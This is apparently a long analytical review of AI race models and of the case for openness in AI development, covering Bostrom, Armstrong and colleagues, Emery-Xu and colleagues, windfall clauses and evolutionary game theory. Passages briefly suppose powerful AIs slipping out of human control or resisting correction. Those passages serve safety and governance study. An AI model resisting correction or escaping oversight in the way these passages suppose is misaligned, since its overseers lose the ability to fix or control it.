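The blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cited Bostrom's paper and applied the argument to real laboratories. It said that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check anything dangerous. OpenAI then became a credible competitor, and by publishing its results it also helped others who might care less about safety. Only the help to others is an effect of openness, because a secretive OpenAI with the same staff and money would also have reduced DeepMind's lead. The post said it was more likely, however, that neither laboratory was working on anything closely relevant to superintelligence, in which case publishing the work was better than keeping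 it secret.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

OpenAI's founders also made a safety argument for wide access. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Sam Altman expected that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people are good and together contain the rest. He reasoned that if there were only one very powerful AI and it went wrong, nothing could counteract it.

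The blogger Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that Altman and Musk were assuming somebody could control the AI. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish. Dr Amoral is already faster. If Dr Good also publishes everything, Dr Amoral can download the plans and launch while Dr Good is still testing. Alexander conceded that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because there would be many AIs of similar ability and time to adjust them. If an AI went from the level of an animal to far above human level in a month, the other AIs would have no time to restrain it.

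Bostrom argues that even if AI improves slowly, several AIs of similar ability could all be outside human control, and their rivalry need not help people. Competition among members of our own species did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them. Open development could also lead laboratories to use the same code, so their AIs might share a flaw and fail together. Even systems without a common flaw might interact badly, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. A balance of power could also end as soon as one AI made a breakthrough.

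Bostrom adds that if having several AIs did help, it might be better for a single developer to build them all, since that developer could match their abilities more closely. Its AIs might be too similar, but so might those of separate developers who shared their code. He therefore can't say whether openness would make a diverse set of AIs more likely.

Bostrom also tries to give the best version of the founders' argument. Perhaps AIs of the same design would be safe together as long as they had different goals. Different developers would naturally give them different goals, whereas a single developer would not want to build an AI that worked for somebody else. The AIs might then compete for human customers, as companies do. But companies compete under a state that can enforce the law. Without a state strong enough to restrain the AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of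 seventeenth-century Europe, which could only hope to join the winning side.

Some supporters of openness did not expect many equal AIs either. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), a reply to Alexander, argued that early human-level AI would need more computing power than most institutions have. Hibbard expected the first systems to earn money that would buy more intelligence, until a few large AIs shaped everyone's lives. Hibbard wanted openness so that the public could see what those AIs were for, and feared above all that companies would use them to manipulate people. Hibbard also thought that a secret project like Dr Amoral's would be hard to hide because of the resources it used, and that governments could stop it if the public demanded it. This answers Alexander, but only if governments find such projects in time and are willing to stop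 their own.

### Who would gain power

A closer race makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom counts this in favour of openness, though how much it matters depends on whose wishes would otherwise prevail.

A closer race also makes a singleton less likely. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with one coordinated decision-maker at the highest level. Such an order could be a dictatorship or a system in which many people's wishes shape the future together. Someone can therefore oppose control by a small group and still want a singleton.

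Bostrom sees serious dangers in a world without robust global coordination. One is that engineering a devastating microbe could become cheap while defending against it remained very expensive. If many independent powers had the technology, one of them would probably release the microbe eventually, by accident, in war or as part of a blackmail attempt. Another danger is that digital minds might suffer. Their owners would gain by making more copies until an extra worker earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware, and a country that passed laws to protect these workers could lose business to countries that didn't. Robust global coordination might prevent both outcomes, and Bostrom expects it to be easier when fewer parties have advanced AI.

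Bostrom judges the political effects of a closer race to be negative overall for reducing existential risk, but he gives no probabilities. Someone who thinks a singleton would probably be a tyranny could accept each of his points and reach the opposite conclusion.

How openness affects existing powers, such as governments and large companies, depends on what is scarce. If everybody has the same algorithms but computing power is scarce, influence over AI will go to those who can buy or control computers, mostly those who already have wealth and power. If computers are plentiful and only a final idea is missing, openness helps small groups instead.

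A footnote in Bostrom's paper illustrates the second case with a small model. Building an AI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n researchers finds it with probability q = 1 − e^(−nry). The chances of finding all k ideas are pᵏ and qᵏ, so the group's advantage is (q/p)ᵏ. If ry = 0.1 and the group has ten members, p is 0.095 and q is 0.632:

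| Ideas needed | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6-fold |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44-fold |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 290-fold |

When research is secret, everyone has to find all the ideas for themselves, and a large group has an enormous advantage over an individual. When everyone publishes, researchers add to a common stock until only one idea is missing, and the group's advantage falls to 6.6-fold. If ten people each work alone and one idea is missing, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63 per cent, the same as for the group. If three ideas are missing and nobody shares, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is below 1 per cent. Openness therefore gives scattered individuals a much better chance of making the final discovery.

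Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic, and it ignores differences in computing power. In 2016 he thought it unclear whether hardware or ideas would be the constraint. According to OpenAI (2024), its founders realised in early 2017 that human-level AI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year.

Alexander has since revised part of the 2015 argument for the same reason. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, explains that critics of OpenAI's plan had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and did not yet know how much computing power and training would matter. If they had been right, anyone with a published model could have become a leading developer. People can use today's open-weight models, but Alexander thinks most people can't improve on them. This is closer to the case in which hardware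 is scarce and openness favours those who already have money.

### What outsiders contribute

Openness also lets people outside a project study its AI and make it both safer and more powerful. Bostrom suggests that safety might gain more, because developers get frequent, objective feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe. They can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety, and outsiders may correct this bias. He compares this to the debate over experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily, in which epidemiologists from a neighbouring field argued with the flu researchers most directly involved.

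Safety also benefits everyone, so people with no commercial stake in a project may be relatively more willing to work on safety. If a project were unusually altruistic, however, outsiders could dilute its concern for safety. Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves unusually altruistic, which makes this an easy excuse for secrecy. He also notes that outsiders may prefer to work on capabilities because the work is more fun or shows off their skills better.

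The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more confident about the benefits of openness. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, he argued that open development was much more likely to produce a robust and beneficial AI, because many different people would work on it and commercial goals would not narrow their thinking. He added that a small expert group could still take the public code and perfect its own version. Goertzel accepted that secrecy might be reasonable if one simple trick gave whoever knew it a huge advantage. But if AI were a combination of many parts that took years to develop, he thought a company would probably lose its secrets anyway as employees left.

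Goertzel's evidence was the high quality of large open-source projects, with Linux as an inexact comparison. Developers can usually correct a flaw in such software once somebody finds it. Slate Star Codex had already pointed out that a very powerful AI might resist correction, so a method that works well for operating systems could fail where it mattered most. Bostrom is less sure than Goertzel that open development would produce a better design. It might encourage contributors to make small improvements without looking for the best overall structure, or it might produce more modular systems, and he can't say how either would affect the control problem.

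Information about capabilities also lets governments and the public prepare, and it could direct more money to safety research when the danger is greatest. A government can use it to tell when it would have to take over a leading project to keep control. Publishing source code makes such a takeover harder, because many others then already have the technology. Whether a takeover would be good depends partly on who would control advanced AI without one.

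### A verdict for each kind of openness

Bostrom ends with a separate judgement on each kind of disclosure:

| What developers disclose | Main benefit | Main danger | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Wider use of AI and more outside scrutiny | A closer race, with less room for safety work | Good in the near term, but possibly harmful near the end of the race |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | More people can work on the control problem | Disclosure of other sensitive information | Clearly good if little else gets out |
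| Capabilities and expectations | Better planning and public oversight | A more intense race | Mixed |
| Values, goals and governance | Trust, and support for projects with widely attractive goals | None named | Generally good |

Bostrom thinks sharing data is much like sharing science and code, except that it may also invade people's privacy. Many data sets are useful for only one application, so they matter less to the race.

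Bostrom relies on the race model to assess the danger of disclosing capabilities. In that model, more information makes some races riskier and others safer. He also leaves open who should receive the information. Some people would tell only experts and officials because they fear a wide public debate would do more harm than good, while others think the public should decide something so important.

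Krakovna agreed with much of this but wanted finer distinctions between kinds of technical information. Other researchers need papers and data more than code, and they would struggle to rebuild a system from a paper alone. Publishing all the code for a general AI would be far more dangerous, because anyone with enough computers could run it and nobody might be able to shut it down. Krakovna would still publish the code that defines the AI's objective, but not the code that pursues it, so that people could check whether the objective represented society's values.

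Withholding the code partly addresses Bostrom's main worry, because a rival that has to rebuild the system loses time, so the leader keeps some of its lead. The published objective would be less reassuring, since an AI may not do what its designers intended even when everyone approves of their intentions. Krakovna also pointed out that it is hard to verify how much a company shares, which makes complete openness and complete secrecy hard to enforce. The proposed remedy was for the leading companies to write joint guidelines.

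### Starting open and closing later

The main danger of publishing science and code comes near the end of the race. If advanced AI is still far away, what a developer publishes today would probably have spread by the time it arrives even without publication. A project could therefore publish for years and stop when its work became dangerous.

Openness was supposed to assure others that they would share in the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom points out that a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes gives them no such assurance, so they have as much reason as before to fear losing the race. An irreversible commitment would be more convincing, but it would oblige the developer to keep publishing even when that had become dangerous. He adds in a footnote that switching from closed to open may be easier than the reverse. If so, a project that starts out open gives up an option it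 might later want.

OpenAI's leaders had already discussed such a change in private. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces an exchange from 2 January 2016 that became public through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Hassabis had warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and had sent a link to Alexander's post. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

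This was three weeks after OpenAI's founding statement and about four months before O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) linked to Bostrom's working paper. Sutskever and Musk did not intend the founding statement as a permanent promise to publish. Their reason for openness in the meantime was the selfish one that Bostrom also describes, that researchers like to work where they can publish.

Sutskever's distinction suggests a solution, because a developer can commit to sharing the benefits without publishing the science. Bostrom recommends that developers own stock in one another, form joint ventures and pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a neutral third party monitoring their progress. Unlike publishing discoveries, these measures would reduce enmity without bringing the teams' capabilities closer together.

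### Present people and future generations

Whether openness is desirable also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligent AI could greatly extend people's lives, each year of delay would mean that many people now alive die before they could benefit. Someone who gives them strong priority over future generations therefore has a reason to favour openness if it speeds AI up. A few years' delay matters little if everyone who might ever live counts equally, because an existential disaster would prevent an enormous number of future lives.

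Still, some delays could be worthwhile even if present people took priority. Suppose that success would save everyone then alive and that a disaster would kill them all. Nearly half a per cent of the population would die during six months of control work, but the delay would still benefit present people as a whole if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about half a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by nearly ten points. The two views are therefore likely to agree about a short pause that greatly improves safety, but disagree about a long delay that improves it only slightly.

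Present people might also prefer a closer race because it would distribute the benefits more widely. The resources of a future civilisation could be so vast that a tiny share would give one person almost everything they could use. Getting some share would then matter far more to an individual than getting a large one. Bostrom considers a closer race more plausibly desirable from this point of view, but present people would also face the greater risk of disaster.

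### Testing the argument

Very little of Bostrom's analysis follows from mathematics. The model of key ideas shows how sharing can help small groups, and the race model supports only the claim that closer competition leads to greater risks. Bostrom relies on judgement for the rest, including the claims that outsiders help safety more than capabilities and that the political effects are negative overall. He says that many points he covers in a few words could each fill a paper. He never weighs the harm of a closer race against the benefit of outside scrutiny to reach a final answer on openness about science and code. He does recommend partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans.

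Bostrom also applies different standards to the speed of development and the closeness of the race. He expects a small increase in openness to have a small effect on speed, but when he considers closeness, he imagines a world in which everybody has the same algorithms, or even the same code. A small increase in openness would presumably bring rivals only a little closer. His argument is therefore much stronger against a general practice of publishing everything until the end of the race than against one laboratory's decision to publish a paper in 2016.

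The argument also depends on how a leader would use its lead. In the race model, a team that is far ahead takes full precautions because it knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. A real leader may be overconfident, and Bostrom's remarks about self-deception suggest that this is likely. Secrecy would then give the leader time to pause but shut out critics who might persuade it to pause. If the leader is careless, its publications might even help a more careful rival catch up.

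Gan uses a formal model to reach the opposite conclusion about openness. If every laboratory publishes its discoveries about capabilities immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. A laboratory that speeds up its research also advances all the others, so it bears all the danger it adds. Because speed brings no advantage, the laboratories slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Bostrom considered a similar loss of incentive when he discussed a general rule, but he treated the reduced investment in research as a drawback, whereas in Gan's model the loss of incentive makes the race safer.

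Bostrom and Gan differ mainly in how complete they assume openness to be. In Bostrom's scenario, rivals are close but one can still win by skipping six months of safety work, whereas in Gan's ideal case nobody can win by going faster. Gan acknowledges that real developers delay publication and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also use what they publish. As long as a developer can still gain a few months' lead, Bostrom's description seems closer to reality, so partial openness about capabilities research could be more dangerous than either full openness or full secrecy.

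Bostrom mostly treats openness as a cause of racing, but racing can also affect openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites his paper, argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy and so hinder robust public debate about the risks. If developers stop publishing as their rivals get closer, the last stage of the race may be less open than Bostrom feared. The leader might then keep more of its lead, but outsiders would know less about whether it was using that lead to make its AI safe.

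## Which assumptions produce the results

The 2013 race model depends on seven simplifying assumptions. Relaxing them doesn't always make the race look safer:

| Assumption | What depends on it | Effect on disaster risk of relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | The pressure to finish first | Lower if losers share the prize, higher if they can still launch their own AI |
| No luck | The recklessness of nearly equal teams | Usually lower |
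| A one-for-one trade of safety for speed | The result that cheaper precautions make the race safer | Either way |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | The irrelevance of the losers' precautions | Higher |
| Equal enmity | A single rule for every team's safety level | Depends on how hostile the closest rivals are |
| One simultaneous choice | Teams' inability to respond to a rival's restraint | Either way |
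| No regulator | The lack of any outside limit on cutting corners | Lower if the rules bind every team |

### What the losers get

Teams in the model cut precautions because only one of them can win. Letting losers keep part of the prize would have the same effect as lowering enmity. For example, if two teams cared only about their market share, and the winner took 70 per cent and the loser 30 per cent, the loser would get 0.43 times as much as the winner. Enmity (e) would then be 0.57 instead of 1, and the teams would take more precautions.

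Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from this contest. In the model, laboratories compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. A common rule on research would reduce that risk. Removing the contest alone achieves more than 90 per cent of the reduction if racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 69 per cent if the chance is 25 per cent. But each laboratory also ignores the danger it creates for the others, and the contest's share of the reduction depends on which of the two problems is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

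The race also ends when somebody builds the first AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the same assumption in a model of two states deciding whether to pause. They point out that the losing state could still try to build its own system. The world would then face a second risk of disaster after surviving the first.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model but add luck. Two states race to build a powerful military technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, and its performance is k = x − s. State i then beats state j with probability

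1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead in performance is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 60 per cent of the time at m = 4 and 73 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model, in which any lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology refines an old one.

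Two equally capable states show how much luck matters. Suppose that both know they are equal and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es, so it gains emsε/4. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its technology is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

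s = 2/(me),

up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.9, each state chooses a safety level of 0.56 if m is 4 and 0.22 if m is 10. Without luck, both would choose 0. The 2013 result that nearly equal teams take almost no precautions therefore needs a race in which a hair's breadth decides the winner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their proof for public information is weaker than for the other two cases, because it compares only very high and very low values of m. In their simulations of that case, risk rises sharply with m and then falls slightly when m exceeds 20.

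Roussel and colleagues use the same formula for winning but allow only two choices. A state can pause, which is safe, or race, which brings a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. If two equal states gain nothing when the rival wins, then under the paper's formulas a mutual pause is stable at m = 10 only if the harm to each state from a disaster is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. At m = 5 the threshold falls to about 0.8, because racing gives less of an advantage.

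They describe this luck as uncertainty about whether superintelligent AI is possible at all, but one of the two states always wins, so the formula represents only uncertainty about which one.

### Does public information make a race safer?

When states learn each other's capabilities, the effect on safety depends on how far apart they are. If the gap is wide, the leader can be careful and still expect to win, and the laggard has little to gain by cutting safety. If the gap is narrow, both may cut safety sharply. In a plain-language summary of *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that public knowledge of capabilities keeps a state from racing in the mistaken belief that it is behind.

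In the model, luck makes a close race less dangerous but an uneven one somewhat more dangerous. At e = 0.9 and m = 4, two equally capable states face a 44 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 100 per cent without luck. If one state is ahead by a full point of capability, it takes full precautions and wins 83 per cent of the time. The laggard chooses a safety level of about 0.4, so the overall risk is 10 per cent, compared with zero without luck.

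Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the first effect usually outweighs the second, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, where the capability spread (µ) is 1.44 and e is 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. They explain that as luck becomes more important, states raise their safety levels faster if they know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

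For the limit without luck, the article says that public information is riskier when µ is greater than ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). The cube is a mistake. With two teams and µ of at least e + 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues make public information riskier if

1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) > (e + 1)²/(3µ²).

Multiplying both sides by 3µ² and cancelling leaves 3eµ − e² > (e + 1)², so the condition should be

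µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

At e = 0.5 the correct threshold is 1.67 and the printed one is 2.42. At µ = 2, which lies between them, public information is riskier, but the printed condition implies the opposite. Neither threshold applies to the article's main example, because 1.44 is less than e + 1. The original formulas for that range give nearly equal risks of 49.48 per cent with public information and 49.47 per cent with private information.

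The comparison has a more serious problem at lower values of m. If the capability spread is almost zero, both states know they are equal whatever anyone has disclosed, so all three information cases should give the same safety level. At e = 1 that level is 2/m. The article's results for no information and public information match it, but its formula for private information gives only about 1.4/m.

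That formula calculates a state's chance of winning from the two states' capabilities and ignores the difference in their precautions. If luck plays no part, this doesn't change the result, because the more capable state wins whether or not precautions are counted. With luck, the chance of winning also depends on the size of the lead, and the more capable state's lead in performance is smaller than its lead in capability because it takes more precautions.

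Solving the private case directly from the article's payoffs, with µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 4, gives a disaster risk of about 24 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent with public information. This reverses the published result, in which public information is safer at m = 4. The two effects that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe are real, but their example doesn't show that luck makes disclosure safe. The better case for disclosure is still in the 2013 paper, where public information is safer if enmity and the capability spread are both low.

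### Disasters that losers cause

A laboratory that is about to lose may still run a dangerous test. Emery-Xu and colleagues represent this by making the chance of a safe outcome a weighted average of both states' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. At γ = 1 only the winner's safety level counts, as in the 2013 model, and at γ = 0.5 both count equally. They call this the sharing of safety, meaning that both states' precautions affect the outcome, not that the states exchange safety methods.

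Risk rises as the loser's weight grows, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. Some of the benefit goes to its rival, in the cases where the rival wins. For two equal states with public information, the earlier formula becomes

s = 2[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(me).

At e = 0.9 and m = 4, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 lowers each state's safety level from 0.56 to 0.31 and raises the risk from 44 to 69 per cent. When states differ in capability, the risk also rises because the loser's safety level now affects it, and the loser is usually the weaker state, which has chosen a lower safety level.

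Enmity raises risk more in such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when m is high and both states' precautions affect safety, risk can approach its maximum even at low enmity. In their account, enmity can arise because states are bitter rivals, as the United States and Germany were during the Second World War, or because the technology brings such a large advantage that even a mild rival's victory would be harmful. A technology that brings a smaller advantage, such as a better fighter jet, would not tempt a state to take extreme risks, even against an enemy.

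Averaging the developers' risks still allows for only one disaster. If two developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does so is 36 per cent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) takes independent risks as its main case and compares it with the case in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

### The price of precautions

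In the 2013 model, where each unit of safety takes away one unit of speed, making safety easier to achieve always lowers the risk unless the risk is already zero. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model in which this does not always hold. Suppose researchers find an easier way to make AI systems safer. Each company could keep its present performance and gain the extra safety, or build a more powerful and riskier system to beat its rivals. Competition can cancel the whole benefit, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

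The exception is a company already close to the highest performance it can achieve. It can't use the savings to go faster, so its system does become safer. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built the app with Trager, draws the odd conclusion that small safety discoveries may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already pushing performance to its limit.

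In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more powerful. If performance rises by 1 per cent and spending on safety stays the same, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about θ per cent. When extra computing power helps both kinds of work equally, cheaper computing makes a race between identical developers more dangerous if θ is above 1, and safer if it is below 1. They tested this on many sets of parameter values instead of proving it, and call their results robust observations about the model.

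θ can even be negative, if customers will buy only systems that are safe. Self-driving cars may be an example. Competition on performance then encourages safety too, which is the possibility that early critics accused the race model of ignoring.

### Unequal teams

Every team in the 2013 model has the same enmity towards every other. But with two teams and public information, only the runner-up's enmity affects the result, because the leader needs only to stop the runner-up from undercutting it on safety. A leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.6 against a runner-up with enmity 0.5, but only 0.3 against one with enmity 1. Measures to reduce hostility would therefore help most if they reached the team close behind the leader.

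Teams may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. Under this assumption, races that include autocracies are riskier, partly because a democracy lowers its own safety level when its rival is less careful.

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, supporting the more careful developer is reliably the right choice for outsiders only in special cases, such as when only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer believes that safety is extremely easy. When developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the one that worries less, because the more worried developer will not compromise as much on safety to compete.

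The effect of a subsidy also depends on its size. A smaller one can increase the chance of disaster, but a very large one lets a single developer get so far ahead of its rivals that it can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero.

Roussel and colleagues present the severity of a disaster as a major difference between their model and the 2013 one. They let a disaster cost a state C, measured against a safe victory worth 1, and C can exceed 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. But the 2013 model only compares outcomes, so it can represent the same preferences with an enmity of

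e = W/(1 + C).

With W = 1, a disaster cost of 1 is equivalent to enmity of 0.5, and a cost of 4 to enmity of 0.2, so states that fear a disaster more act as if they were less hostile to each other. Roussel and colleagues add the assumption that states choose between only two policies. Under this assumption, a mutual pause can be stable as long as each state trusts the other, and a leader can also pause while a laggard races to overtake it.

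*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states will rationally drop their safeguards if they see the loss from coming second as unlimited. It adds that a company in an ordinary market can wait and let the first mover make the mistakes, but waiting gives no protection against a disaster that harms everyone.

### One choice and no regulator

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels once and at the same time, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. Letting teams respond to one another can lead to restraint or more racing. In the continuous-time model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two tied firms both pause while their AI is not too far ahead of safety research, but race once it is.

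The model also has no government to punish careless teams. Jensen and colleagues summarise earlier work by Han and others, who found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but that taxes, unlike subsidies, could go too far and hold back useful innovation. That work assumed a single authority over all developers, whereas competing states each have a reason to regulate too little.

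To slow a race, rules also have to address the reason for racing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up.

### Promising to share the prize

A windfall clause could reduce the reward for winning if no regulator can remove it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a race in which the winner donates a share τ of its profits. Every firm, whether it won or lost, values a donated pound at 1 − d, where d is the discount on donated money.

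If the AI is safe, the winner's payoff falls from 1 to 1 − τd. A loser now receives (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d), which combines its view of the rival's remaining profits with its view of the donation. The difference between the two payoffs is e(1 − τ), compared with e before. Dividing this by the winner's payoff gives the enmity that determines the firms' behaviour:

effective enmity = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

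For example, if enmity e = 0.8, d = 0.4 and firms pledge half their profits, they act as though e were 0.5. A full pledge reduces it to 0. If d = 1, so that firms consider the donation worthless, a partial pledge has no effect, because it makes both winning and avoiding disaster less attractive.

Firms could sign a pledge before or after they learn who is ahead. Suppose they sign afterwards, when the leader is 0.25 ahead at e = 0.5 and so chooses a safety level of 0.5. If d = 0.4, a pledge of 62.5 per cent is just enough to make full precautions the leader's best choice. Even after the donation, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the runner-up's rises from 0.25 to 0.56. In general, a leader with safety level s gains from a suitable pledge if d is no more than 1/(1 + s). A leader far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway would only lose part of its profits by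 signing.

Firms find the promise more attractive when they have more competitors. At e = 0.5 and µ = 2, five firms that expect public information will sign an early full pledge at a discount of up to 0.67, compared with about 0.4 for two firms. At a discount of 0.67, the five firms sign even though they would prefer a rival's victory to the donation.

These results depend on every firm joining, because the clause in the paper takes effect only when all competitors have signed. This condition stops anyone from benefiting without making the promise, but it also lets a single firm block the agreement. The paper also assumes that one firm wins and that firms can't renegotiate. It leaves clauses that cross borders or include competitors other than firms to later research. A state that wants AI for military superiority would be a hard case, because it can't donate its lead the way it can donate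 money.

### Historical races as evidence

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their account of information with four cases from the Cold War, choosing one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge:

| Case | What rivals knew | Gap with the leader | Risk, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet missile race | Private | Large | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
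| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| South African bomb | Private | Small | Low |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. In their model, a leader that learns it is far ahead should relax, but by their own figures, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it had discovered its lead. The case also concerns the mass production of a weapon, which they elsewhere distinguish from a race to invent one.

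The space race fits better. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January. The public success of a close rival sped up the American work. However, the danger fell mainly on people involved in the programmes, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the overall risk was probably low.

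Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons reveal their nuclear activities and receive help with peaceful technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that these states stay out of the race because everyone can see how far behind they are. The researchers also mention the threat of international retaliation, which could explain the same restraint. They attribute North Korea's decision to build a bomb to high enmity, but without a separate measure of enmity, that could explain almost any exception.

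South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The article calls the first one thermonuclear, but South Africa's weapons were simpler fission bombs. The country's secrecy did not provoke rivals into a race. It is hard to see why South Africa counts as having a small gap with the leader, since both superpowers had thousands of weapons.

The example given of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer, and the US government was spending heavily and moving faster. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have increased spending and secrecy even if the physics had remained uncertain.

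These cases, which Emery-Xu and colleagues present as illustrations, show that states sometimes reason as the model assumes. They can't show how often, because there is only one case for each combination and the researchers knew the outcomes when they chose them. A real test would select races by the size of the gap and by what each side knew, and only then measure how many precautions each side took. It would also need to separate the effect of information from the effects of war, alliances and sanctions.

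## Models in which the race unfolds over time

In the 2013 model, each team picks a safety level and then waits for the result. Real developers have more options. A team that has fallen behind may catch up, or take a desperate risk because it can't catch up. A team can speed up in response to a rival, and the rival may hold back if it expects this. A team can also stop, which makes most sense if it expects others to notice and follow. Theorists have added these possibilities one or two at a time, and their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different things about what happens when a team holds back.

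### Developers that copy success

Han and colleagues, whose work on taxes and subsidies for safety came up earlier, use evolutionary game theory. Two developers compete over many rounds, and in each round a developer either takes precautions or skips them. Skipping them saves money and time but risks a setback that would make the developer lose everything it would have won. Developers copy others that earn more instead of working out a best strategy, so strategies that earn more spread.

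Suppose that the final prize is far larger than anything earned on the way and is worth 1 if won at the safe pace. Unsafe work is f times as fast but ends in disaster with probability p. Two safe developers can each expect 1/2, while two unsafe ones can each expect (1 − p)f/2 because they reach the prize sooner. Developers as a group therefore do better with precautions if p > 1 − 1/f. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize unless there is a disaster, so it can expect (1 − p)f. Precautions therefore spread by copying only if safe developers can expect more than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3f).

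If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as careful work, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, unsafe work spreads although every developer would earn more if all were careful, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, careful work spreads without regulation. Below 33 per cent, everyone in the model gains from unsafe work, and a rule against it does harm. For races with a more distant prize, Han and colleagues also found conditions in which a regulator should encourage risk-taking.

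The case against regulation depends on counting only the developers' gains and losses, as the model does. If a disaster also hurt the public, precautions would be worthwhile at a lower level of risk, and regulation would help in more cases.

Some developers in the model start carefully and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This retaliation protects them less in a short race, because an unsafe rival can win before it has lost much.

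### The laggard's gamble

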